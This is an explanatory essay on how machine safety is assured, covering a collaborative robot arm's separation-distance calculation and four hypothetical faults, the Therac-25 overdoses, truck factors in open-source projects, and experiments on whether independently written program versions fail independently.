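# Assurance methods for machine safety: formal verification, testing, audits and organisational safeguards compared

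## What has to be shown before a machine counts as safe

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long had to provide it for presses, lifts and aircraft, and now also for robots and other machines that act without a person at the controls. They can prove mathematically that a program has some property, test the machine and keep records of how it runs, add a separate device that blocks a dangerous action, invite outsiders to audit the work, or tighten the rules and habits of the organisation that builds the machine. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and a machine may look excellent on one kind and poor on another.

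The definition includes the word "acceptably" because nobody can build a moving machine that carries no risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and someone has to show that the machine stays below that level.

### A hazard and a safety function

One example is a robot arm, bolted to a factory floor, that moves parts from one bench to another. It has no fence because workers come and go with material all day. A camera covers the floor, and a program trained on example images to recognise people works out how far away the nearest person is. The arm must stop before anyone reaches it.

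A hazard is a state of the machine that can lead to harm, in this case the arm moving at speed within reach of a person. Engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to control it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), an international standard for machine controls, lists inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for the user. For the arm, engineers first ask whether a light, slow arm could do the job, then whether a fence or a sensor could keep people away from it while it moves, and only then what to print on the warning sign. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, also puts inherent safety ahead of anything that depends on electronics.

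If the work needs a fast robot arm and an open floor, the remaining protection is a safety function, which is a function intended to prevent or limit a particular harm. Here, it stops the arm when someone comes near. The IEC uses the term functional safety for the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. In this example, if the camera, the program or the brakes fail at the wrong moment, the arm hits somebody.

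Robot engineers call this function speed and separation monitoring. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as preventing contact between a moving robot and an operator by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance. Many cells slow the arm before they stop it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner covers two fields around the robot. The arm slows steadily as a person crosses the outer, warning field and stops when the person enters the inner, protective field. The example arm has only one boundary, and it runs at full speed until someone crosses it, then brakes.

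Stopping makes this arm safe only because it stands on a fixed base. A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, so the stop that protects people from an ordinary machine creates a new hazard (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). Even a fixed arm can sag under its own weight when the power fails. The 2025 robot standard, ISO 10218-1, therefore requires manufacturers to ensure that the arm stays in a safe position during a power failure (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

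### How much distance the arm needs

Where should the boundary lie? Engineers call the answer the protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines as the shortest permissible distance between any moving, hazardous part of the robot and any human in the shared workspace. The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots that ISO has since folded into ISO 10218. For an arm that brakes steadily it reads:

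S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + v_r · T_s / 2 + C + Z

- v_h is the speed at which the person walks towards the arm. If nothing measures it, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person crosses the boundary to the moment the arm begins to brake. Sensor, computer and communication link each use up part of it.
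- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill. The person keeps walking through both periods, which gives the first term.
- v_r is the speed of the arm towards the person. The arm keeps this speed during the reaction time and so covers v_r · T_r. While it brakes, its speed falls evenly to zero and averages half of v_r, hence v_r · T_s / 2. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) states both assumptions openly: constant speed while reacting, constant deceleration while stopping.
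- C is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or other part of the body can get past the boundary before the sensor registers it.
- Z covers measurement error in the positions of the person and the robot.

If the example arm moves at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.3 s, the person walks 0.64 m before the arm is still. The arm travels 0.10 m before it begins to brake and 0.15 m while braking. Adding allowances C + Z of 0.30 m brings S to 1.19 m. The person's walking accounts for more than half of that, which is why delays increase S so much. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

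The formula's result is only as reliable as the times put into it, and published values differ widely even for one model of arm. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a collaborative arm, moving at 5 m/s with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 0.1 s. That is before any allowance for intrusion or for error in the person's position. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used the same model of arm with a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 0.25 m. At 1.0 m/s, a fifth of the speed, those values give 1.48 m. The smaller figure looks too low. Its reaction time is only two cycles of the robot's control loop, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect a person. It also assumes a stopping distance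 of 5 cm, although an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 25 cm.

Engineers could avoid such doubts by setting a wide boundary, but this slows production. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot arm under the conventional distance rule averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its task. Under one of the alternatives they tested, which let the arm leave its path to avoid the person, it finished 994. Workers who lose that much output have a reason to switch the safeguard off. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers to the machine-control standard, reports that designers now have a duty to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function.

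### Specification, verification and validation

The specification is the written statement of what the system must do. DGUV lists what it must now contain for each safety function, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the required reliability, the permitted response time, the behaviour when energy fails and the conditions for a restart. For the example arm, it might read: when a person comes within 1.19 m in automatic operation, the arm shall stop within 0.4 s, hold its position without power, and stay still until an operator resets it.

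Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is right for the real use. A programmer can do much of the verification at a desk by comparing the code with the specified formula. Validation requires knowledge of the factory, such as how heavy the parts are, whether people kneel beside the bench and whether anyone runs. A boundary that assumes an approach speed of 1.6 m/s protects someone walking, but a running worker can reach the arm too soon even if the code implements the boundary perfectly.

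The same test can serve as verification or validation, depending on how the tester sets it up. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) has the tester measure the distance left between the arm and an object after a full stop. This is verification if the tester uses the load and speed named in the specification. If the tester uses the heaviest part that workers actually put in the gripper, the test also checks whether the specification fits the job. Machine standards divide the two differently. The validation clause in ISO 13849-1 also covers checks of the software and of the finished safety function, much of which counts as verification in the sense used here.

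DGUV notes that the people responsible must review the specification before design starts, when errors are cheapest to correct.

### Failure rates, SIL and PL

Parts can fail even when the specification is right and the software follows it. For example, a relay contact can weld shut or a sensor can stop detecting. The standards therefore use two scales of reliability targets for safety functions, and each target sets a maximum rate of dangerous failure.

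IEC 61508 governs electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across all industries and uses safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849 governs the safety-related parts of machine controls and uses performance levels, from PL a to PL e. ISO 10218:2025 governs industrial robots and sets the level that their safety functions must reach. Part 1 covers the arm as the manufacturer supplies it, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) calls an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application and its cell, from design to disposal.

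The rates below for the performance levels are those in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The right-hand column gives the matching SIL.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d and SIL 2 thus cover the same range of failure rates, from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million. For functions that a machine needs less than once a year, SIL uses the probability of failure per demand instead, but a stop that workers trigger every day is rated by the hour. An arm that works 4,000 hours a year takes 250 years to reach a million hours. A company with a thousand such arms reaches four million hours every year, and at the highest failure rate PL d allows, it should expect about four dangerous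 failures annually. A dangerous failure is a loss of the safety function, and it causes harm only if a person walks in before someone discovers the loss.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d or SIL 2 for every robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires only PL b or SIL 1 for a Class I robot, whose arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. The example arm moves at 1.0 m/s, so it falls into Class II and needs PL d.

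To check whether a design reaches its required level, engineers split the safety function into a chain of parts and add up their failure rates. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens calculation for an emergency stop, in which the button and its wiring contribute 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour and the safety controller 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, far below the ceiling for PL e, but it doesn't yet include the switches that cut the power. Each figure depends on the degree of redundancy, the mean time to a dangerous failure, and the diagnostic coverage, which is the fraction of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. Engineers must also guard against common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason.

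These inputs describe components that wear out or break. A wrong line of code, however, is in every copy of the machine from the first day and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Engineers call this a systematic failure. IEC includes both systematic and random hardware failures in safety integrity, but an error that nobody knows about cannot be included in the calculation. ISO 13849-1 instead addresses systematic failures through procedures. DGUV reports that since 2023 developers have needed a plan for guarding against such failures in specification, implementation and modification. The standard's section on software contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. An arm can therefore have components good enough for PL d and still injure someone through any of the four faults that follow.

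### Four faults

Fault A is a coding error. The programmer multiplies v_h by T_s alone, leaving out the person's movement during the reaction time. This shortens the boundary distance by 0.16 m, from the specified 1.19 m to 1.03 m. The arm still stops, and on most days nobody would notice a difference, because the missing distance comes out of the 0.30 m allowance. But a worker who walks in briskly with a hand stretched out may reach the arm while it is still moving.

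In fault B the code correctly implements a wrong requirement. Someone measured the stopping time of 0.3 s with an empty gripper. With a part in the gripper the arm needs 0.5 s to stop, so the boundary should be at 1.61 m, not 1.19 m. The allowance included in the 1.19 m is too small to make up the difference, because the person and the arm together close 1.31 m before the arm stops. Even with perfect sensor readings, they make contact while the arm is moving at about 0.14 m/s, or about 0.46 m/s if a reaching hand and measurement error have used up the whole allowance. The effect of load on braking is known. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-1 requires stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 percent of speed, payload and extension for robots without a built-in limit on stopping time or distance. The fault arises when the people who build the cell rely on their own measurement and forget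 the load.

Fault C is a perception error. The learned detector misses a crouching person, perhaps because few people crouched in its training images. The formula and the stopping time are correct, but the arm does not brake, whatever the choice of S, because the program has not registered anyone. In their laboratory, Parma and colleagues paired the camera that tracked the operator with a radar-based sensor as a redundant check on the operator's position. This protects against the fault only to the extent that the camera and the sensor do not miss the same people.

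Fault D appears after the arm has run safely for a year, when an update, possibly to a part of the software unrelated to stopping, adds 0.1 s of delay. The reaction time doubles, so the arm needs 1.45 m. The boundary stays at 1.19 m, which leaves 0.04 m of the original allowance. All the evidence the team collected before the update was true at the time.

A careful comparison of the code with the specification would expose fault A but not fault B, because fault B is an error in the specification itself. Fault C could be the detector's failure to meet a specification that covers people in any posture, or a gap in the specification because nobody considered posture. Catching fault D depends on whether anybody repeats the checks after a change.

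### The safety case, and what each method can answer

Engineers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For the arm, the main claim would be that nobody can reach it while it moves. This depends on narrower claims, each of which needs support: the detector finds people, the distance is sufficient, the arm stops in time, and the team checks every update before it goes live. Setting the argument out this way helps a critical reader question specific claims. For example, a reader who asks what supports the figure of 0.3 s would find fault B on seeing that the test sheet lists a payload of zero.

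Safety cases are now used for machines much less predictable than a factory arm. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe mine-inspection drones whose engineers used explicit safety cases alongside hazard analysis and simulation. In another of their examples, researchers monitored the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator as a simulated warehouse ran. They conclude that assurance for autonomous systems remains an unsolved problem, largely because such systems reason in complicated ways in surroundings that engineers cannot fully predict.

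Each assurance method supplies a different part of the argument that a machine is safe. Formal verification, by mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search, can establish whether a program or a model of the system meets a precisely stated specification. Testing and operating records help estimate how often the system fails. An audit adds a check by someone else, and is stronger evidence the more independent that person is of the developer. An organisation's rules and habits determine whether people will find problems and act on them, including problems nobody had thought of when the machine was new. Interlocks and runtime monitors, the separate devices and programs that block or halt dangerous actions, are parts of the machine, so all four methods apply to them as well.

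## When safety depends on one programmer

Fault A, the missing term in the example arm's distance formula, was one programmer's mistake. One programmer also wrote the software for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

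### The machine and its author

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours in two ways. For shallow tissue, the machine aimed electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of electron mode. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam. The main hazard was that the machine could fire a beam at X-ray strength when the turntable was not in the X-ray position.

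AECL and a French partner built the older Therac-20 by adding a computer to a machine that could already run without one, and they kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks.

One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from code for an older model. He used assembly language, in which the programmer spells out the processor's instructions one at a time. The sidebar *Therac-25 software development and design* describes very little documentation and little testing of individual parts of the program, since AECL mostly tested the machine as a whole. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When users questioned this, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". Hours of use mostly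 repeat ordinary treatments and rarely include the unusual ones a tester would deliberately try.

The programmer left AECL in 1986. In a lawsuit over one of the accidents, none of the employees who testified could describe his education or experience, and the parties settled before anyone questioned him.

AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

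### Six overdoses

Doctors measured these doses in rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; the overdose had destroyed her hip |
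| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure; much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

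The physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could have delivered an unspread electron beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It could not reproduce the fault but modified the switches and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The hospital in Yakima relied on that claim when it ruled out the machine as the cause of its first patient's burns.

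### The Tyler error, step by step

The two accidents in Tyler came from a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. Several tasks ran side by side on the Therac-25's computer and communicated by reading and writing the same variables in memory. Leveson and Turner base their explanation of the failure on the account AECL gave to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

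1. The operator means to type "e" for electrons but types "x" for X-rays, the more common treatment. She confirms the remaining fields and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task marks the data entry as complete.
2. The keyboard task also stores the chosen mode and energy in a variable of two bytes. A set-up routine reads one byte and prepares the beam for X-rays. A separate task uses the other byte to position the turntable.
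3. The set-up routine starts adjusting the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds. During this time it repeatedly calls a delay routine, which looks for changes by the operator only while a certain flag is on. The delay routine switches that flag off at the end of its first run.
4. The operator notices her mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line, all within the eight seconds. The flag is already off, so the set-up routine does not register the change.
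5. The turntable task does read the new value, and it moves the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings remain those for X-rays.
6. When the magnets are ready, the set-up routine finds the data entry marked as complete, and the program moves on to the next phase. The screen shows electron mode and "beam ready".

The program never checked the beam settings against the position of the turntable. On 21 March 1986, a patient who should have received 180 rads was hit by a far stronger beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed an underdose, because the beam had saturated the radiation sensors. The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed. The machine fired again, hitting the patient as he was getting up to find help.

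After the second accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. It depended on fast typing, so slow, careful testing of the screen would not have revealed it. Hager had to practise before he was quick enough, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager told him to hurry.

The accident in January 1987 came from a different error. The program checked the turntable only if a one-byte variable was not zero, and it kept the variable above zero by adding one on each pass through a set-up routine. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the value rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed "set" at that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for a lamp used to line up the patient. AECL fixed the error by writing a fixed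 value into the variable instead of counting. Nobody has established which errors caused the first three overdoses, although an FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause.

### The same error on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too. Students trained on one at the University of Chicago, where the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class arrived. After the news from Tyler, he traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. The error put the machine into the same contradictory state, but its protective circuits kept the beam off.

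This is close to a controlled comparison, because the two machines shared a programming error and people died only where AECL had left out the separate hardware. But the models also differed in other ways, and nobody counted how often the error occurred on each, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hardware reduced the risk. AECL acted on this lesson in 1987 by adding a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does, and a hardware interlock on the turntable.

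### Why the author's own checks miss a misunderstanding

Suppose the programmer of the example arm believes that the person's walking matters only once the arm begins to brake. This belief produces fault A, which puts the boundary at 1.03 m. To check the program, he calculates the boundary by hand, but he relies on the same belief, gets 1.03 m again, and records a pass. He then lets the arm approach a stationary dummy, and it stops with 0.78 m to spare. This matches his prediction because his mistake concerns walking and the dummy does not walk.

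If the programmer is thorough, he also asks a colleague to walk in at 1.6 m/s. The arm stops 0.14 m short of her, rather than the 0.30 m his theory predicts. Measuring the gap would reveal the error, but his test sheet only requires him to check whether the arm touches anyone.

If he had understood the formula but mistyped the stopping time as 0.03 s instead of 0.3 s, he would have seen at once that the program's result did not match his hand calculation. A programmer's own tests are good at catching code that does not do what he intended. When the intention itself is wrong, the code, the expected result and the choice of test cases all rest on the same mistaken belief, which is a single point of failure. More tests of the same kind add very little, because they all check the program against that belief.

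The Therac-25 fits this pattern. The program treated data entry as complete once the cursor had reached the command line, although the operator could still move it away. Someone who assumes that operators won't return to a finished form has no reason to test what happens when they do. The fit is not proof, because Leveson and Turner had to infer most of their account of AECL's development practice from letters and testimony, and they do not report who chose the tests.

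If someone else had calculated the boundary, they would have found fault A in a minute, unless they misread the requirement in the same way, as programmers working separately sometimes do.

### When the author leaves

A more familiar risk of depending on one programmer is that this person will also take essential knowledge with them if they leave. Programmers measure this risk by the truck factor, or bus factor, the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would put a project in serious trouble. In 1994 a NIST employee posted an invented report to the Python mailing list that Guido van Rossum, the programming language's creator, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where people objected to Python's heavy dependence on one man.

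Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, retell this story and offer a way to calculate the number from a project's recorded history of changes. Their method gives each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 · FA + 0.164 · DL − 0.321 · ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number everyone else made. If the creator of a file changed it ten times and a colleague changed it five times, the creator scores 5.46 and the colleague 3.34. A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the file's highest score. The colleague's score is 61 percent of the creator's, so the colleague does not count as an author. The algorithm then removes developers one at a time, starting with the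 author of the most files, until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

Among 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 34 percent had a truck factor of one and another 31 percent had a truck factor of two. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, 57. Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if it lost the people counted in its truck factor. Of the 57 projects that gave a clear answer, 30 agreed at least in part. The others mostly replied that somebody else would take over. The remedy developers named most often was documentation, which the Therac-25 largely lacked.

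Later studies counted how many projects lose those people and how many recover. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, followed 1,932 popular projects, of which 57 percent had a truck factor of one. All the core developers left at some point in 16 percent of the projects, and 41 percent of those survived, usually because one new person stepped in. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found that nearly 90 percent had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27 percent of those had recovered. Much of the gap probably comes from the samples, since the earlier study took the most popular projects in each language and the later one included any with at least 20 stars (users' bookmarks) and ten contributors. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026)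 used a cruder measure and found that a single developer had made at least half of the recorded changes in 96 percent of 189.9 million projects, but those projects include a great many private experiments on which nobody's safety depends.

All these figures rest on the assumption that people understand the code they submitted. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI tools have invalidated this assumption, because a person can now add a module to a project without having written or even read it, and the record looks the same either way. He concludes that the truck factor is now meaningless for such code and that reweighting the record cannot fix it. His paper presents an argument and no new measurements, and the claim about reweighting seems too strong, since a record of careful reviews would still give some evidence of who understands what. Even so, a company whose records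 give a truck factor of four can no longer assume that four people could repair the machine.

Counting the people who understand the code, however accurately, would not reveal fault A. If five programmers each write and test their own part of the arm's software, the project has a healthy truck factor, but their misunderstandings are as hard to find as before. The first three Therac-25 overdoses happened in 1985, when the programmer still worked for AECL. Loss of knowledge is more likely to produce something like fault D, because a successor who updates the software may not know that the boundary depends on its reaction time. Documentation would help prevent that kind of fault.

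### Would a better programmer be enough?

A company might respond by hiring a better programmer. Leveson and Turner wrote that a few programming courses do not qualify anyone to produce safety-critical software, which takes extensive study and experience as well as further training. Software engineers needed no certificate in 1993, but Leveson and Turner expected that more accidents of this kind would make certification inevitable, and they mentioned work in Britain on compulsory courses. IEC 61508 now makes organisations responsible for the competence of the people who carry out safety work, including their training, knowledge and experience.

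Such rules are reasonable, but there is little evidence that they reduce dangerous faults. Leveson and Turner recommend training as a lesson from the accidents but do not compare the faults of qualified and unqualified programmers. The Therac-25 accidents are not evidence either way, because nobody knows how well qualified the machine's programmer was. He may have been poorly trained, or an expert who made two subtle timing errors in several years of difficult work.

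*Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which re-examines earlier research on software teams, describes a 2015 study in which Foucault and colleagues compared staff turnover with the density of bugs in open-source modules. They concluded that people joining and leaving a project harmed its quality, while movement within the project did not. This is indirect evidence that experience with a particular program matters, but it is a correlation among volunteers' projects and does not show which certificate an employer should ask for.

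A better programmer makes a misunderstood safety requirement less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose the arm's software has 200 safety requirements and an average programmer misunderstands one in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance of at least one misunderstanding is 87 percent. For a programmer who makes a tenth as many mistakes, it is 18 percent. These rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Tests written by the same programmer will not catch the remaining misunderstandings, because the tests are based on them too.

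Leveson and Turner raise two objections that go further. One is that the Therac-25 was unusual. Most computer-related accidents, they say, come from errors in the requirements, such as an omission or a situation that nobody provided for. In her 2017 retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson made the stronger claim that almost all software-related accidents had involved flawed requirements. Fault B is an example, since even a flawless programmer would have put the boundary too close. Leveson bases her claim on three decades of investigating accidents and reading reports, but neither article gives a count, so the proportion is an expert's judgement. Coding errors and requirements errors are also harder to separate than the claim suggests. The Tyler accidents began with a coding error, but they could happen only because nobody had told the programmer to have the software compare the beam settings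 with the turntable before firing.

Their other objection is that blaming a coding error hides what managers did. The hospitals' reports gave AECL several opportunities to find the problem. The company had no procedure for following up suspected accidents, and in March 1986 it told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and in November the Canadian regulator asked for one, but AECL did not install it at the time. An AECL manager later said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents but not yet installed would have prevented the last overdose. When users asked in 1987 for an independent evaluation of the software, the company replied that this "might not be possible". A more skilled programmer would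 not have changed these decisions, which belong to the organisation's safety culture.

Both objections are sound, but competence is still necessary. Leveson and Turner write that good software engineering will not prevent every error but is "certainly required as a minimum". An organisation with excellent incident reports still needs someone who can recognise a race condition from a physicist's description. Catching wrong requirements also takes competence, though of a wider kind than coding skill. A programmer who knows robots might question the stopping time and catch fault B before writing any code.

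A good programmer is valuable but will still make mistakes sometimes. Leveson and Turner therefore advise engineers to treat the software as a single component, however good its author, and to design the machine so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe.

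## Whether a second programmer, reviewer or AI model removes the weakness

The natural remedy for an author's mistaken belief is to bring in someone who may not share it. A second programmer can write the program again, or a reviewer can read it, and AI models now do both jobs cheaply. How much this helps depends on how often the second programmer, reviewer or model makes the same mistake as the author. Researchers have been measuring this since the 1980s.

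### Writing the program several times

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The machine runs all versions on the same inputs, and a separate routine compares the outputs and uses the majority answer. Two versions are enough if the machine can stop safely when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results.

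The example arm could work the same way. Two programmers each write the boundary calculation, and the arm brakes as soon as either program finds a person too close. If one program contains fault A and calculates 1.03 m, the other still stops the arm at 1.19 m. The protection fails only if both programs go wrong as a person approaches.

If two separately written versions of a program each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. That low rate made the method attractive, but it relies on the assumption that people who work separately make independent mistakes.

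### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometrical conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted 28th program.

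Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. The published failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so having the same teachers cannot explain them.

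Some of these faults closely resemble fault A. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its numbers, so the answers differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version with several faults that also appeared in other people's versions.

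Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99 percent confidence level, the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They limited this conclusion to the program they had studied. They advised against relying on multiple versions where lives are at stake until there was more evidence, but they did not conclude that extra versions are useless.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They wrote that the programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions of a flight-control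 program, in which identical faults had been rare.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They said the UCLA team had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. The distinction matters because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, so the versions had little room to differ. Their own programs were not poor, since the average version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment. They conceded, however, that the inputs in that UCLA experiment may have been chosen to be difficult. A NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of the critics, then ran a similar analysis on 20 programs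 and also found that the failures were not independent.

The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson, since their critics conjectured about what a better process would achieve but did not measure it. The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines cannot be used to estimate an airliner's failure rate, though Knight and Leveson had not claimed they could. It is also hard to see why professionals working on harder problems would share fewer misunderstandings.

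The same data also show a benefit from N-version programming. When the researchers combined the students' programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that people often cite the experiment against the method without mentioning this result. They also warn that the improvement is an average, and that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

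### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. For that one input, two separate versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

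E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that one programmer in ten would introduce fault A into the arm's program, and that the fault matters only when a worker walks in briskly with a hand stretched out, which happens on 1 percent of approaches. Then θ is 0.1 on that 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest.

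- A single version fails with probability E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³.
- Under independence, two versions fail together with probability (10⁻³)² = 10⁻⁶.
- In the model, they fail together with probability E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴.

The true risk that both versions fail is a hundred times what independence predicts, because an input that makes one version fail must be one of the hard ones, on which the other version has a one-in-ten chance of failing too. The second programmer is still worth having, but reduces the risk tenfold, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, rather than a thousandfold.

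Eckhardt and Lee also analysed a more complicated case, in which the average version fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs and at most a tenth of programmers get any given input wrong. A majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure rate below 10⁻⁹ if failures were independent, but 17 in their model. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the vote on that input less reliable, because a larger group of versions is more likely to contain the same mistaken majority.

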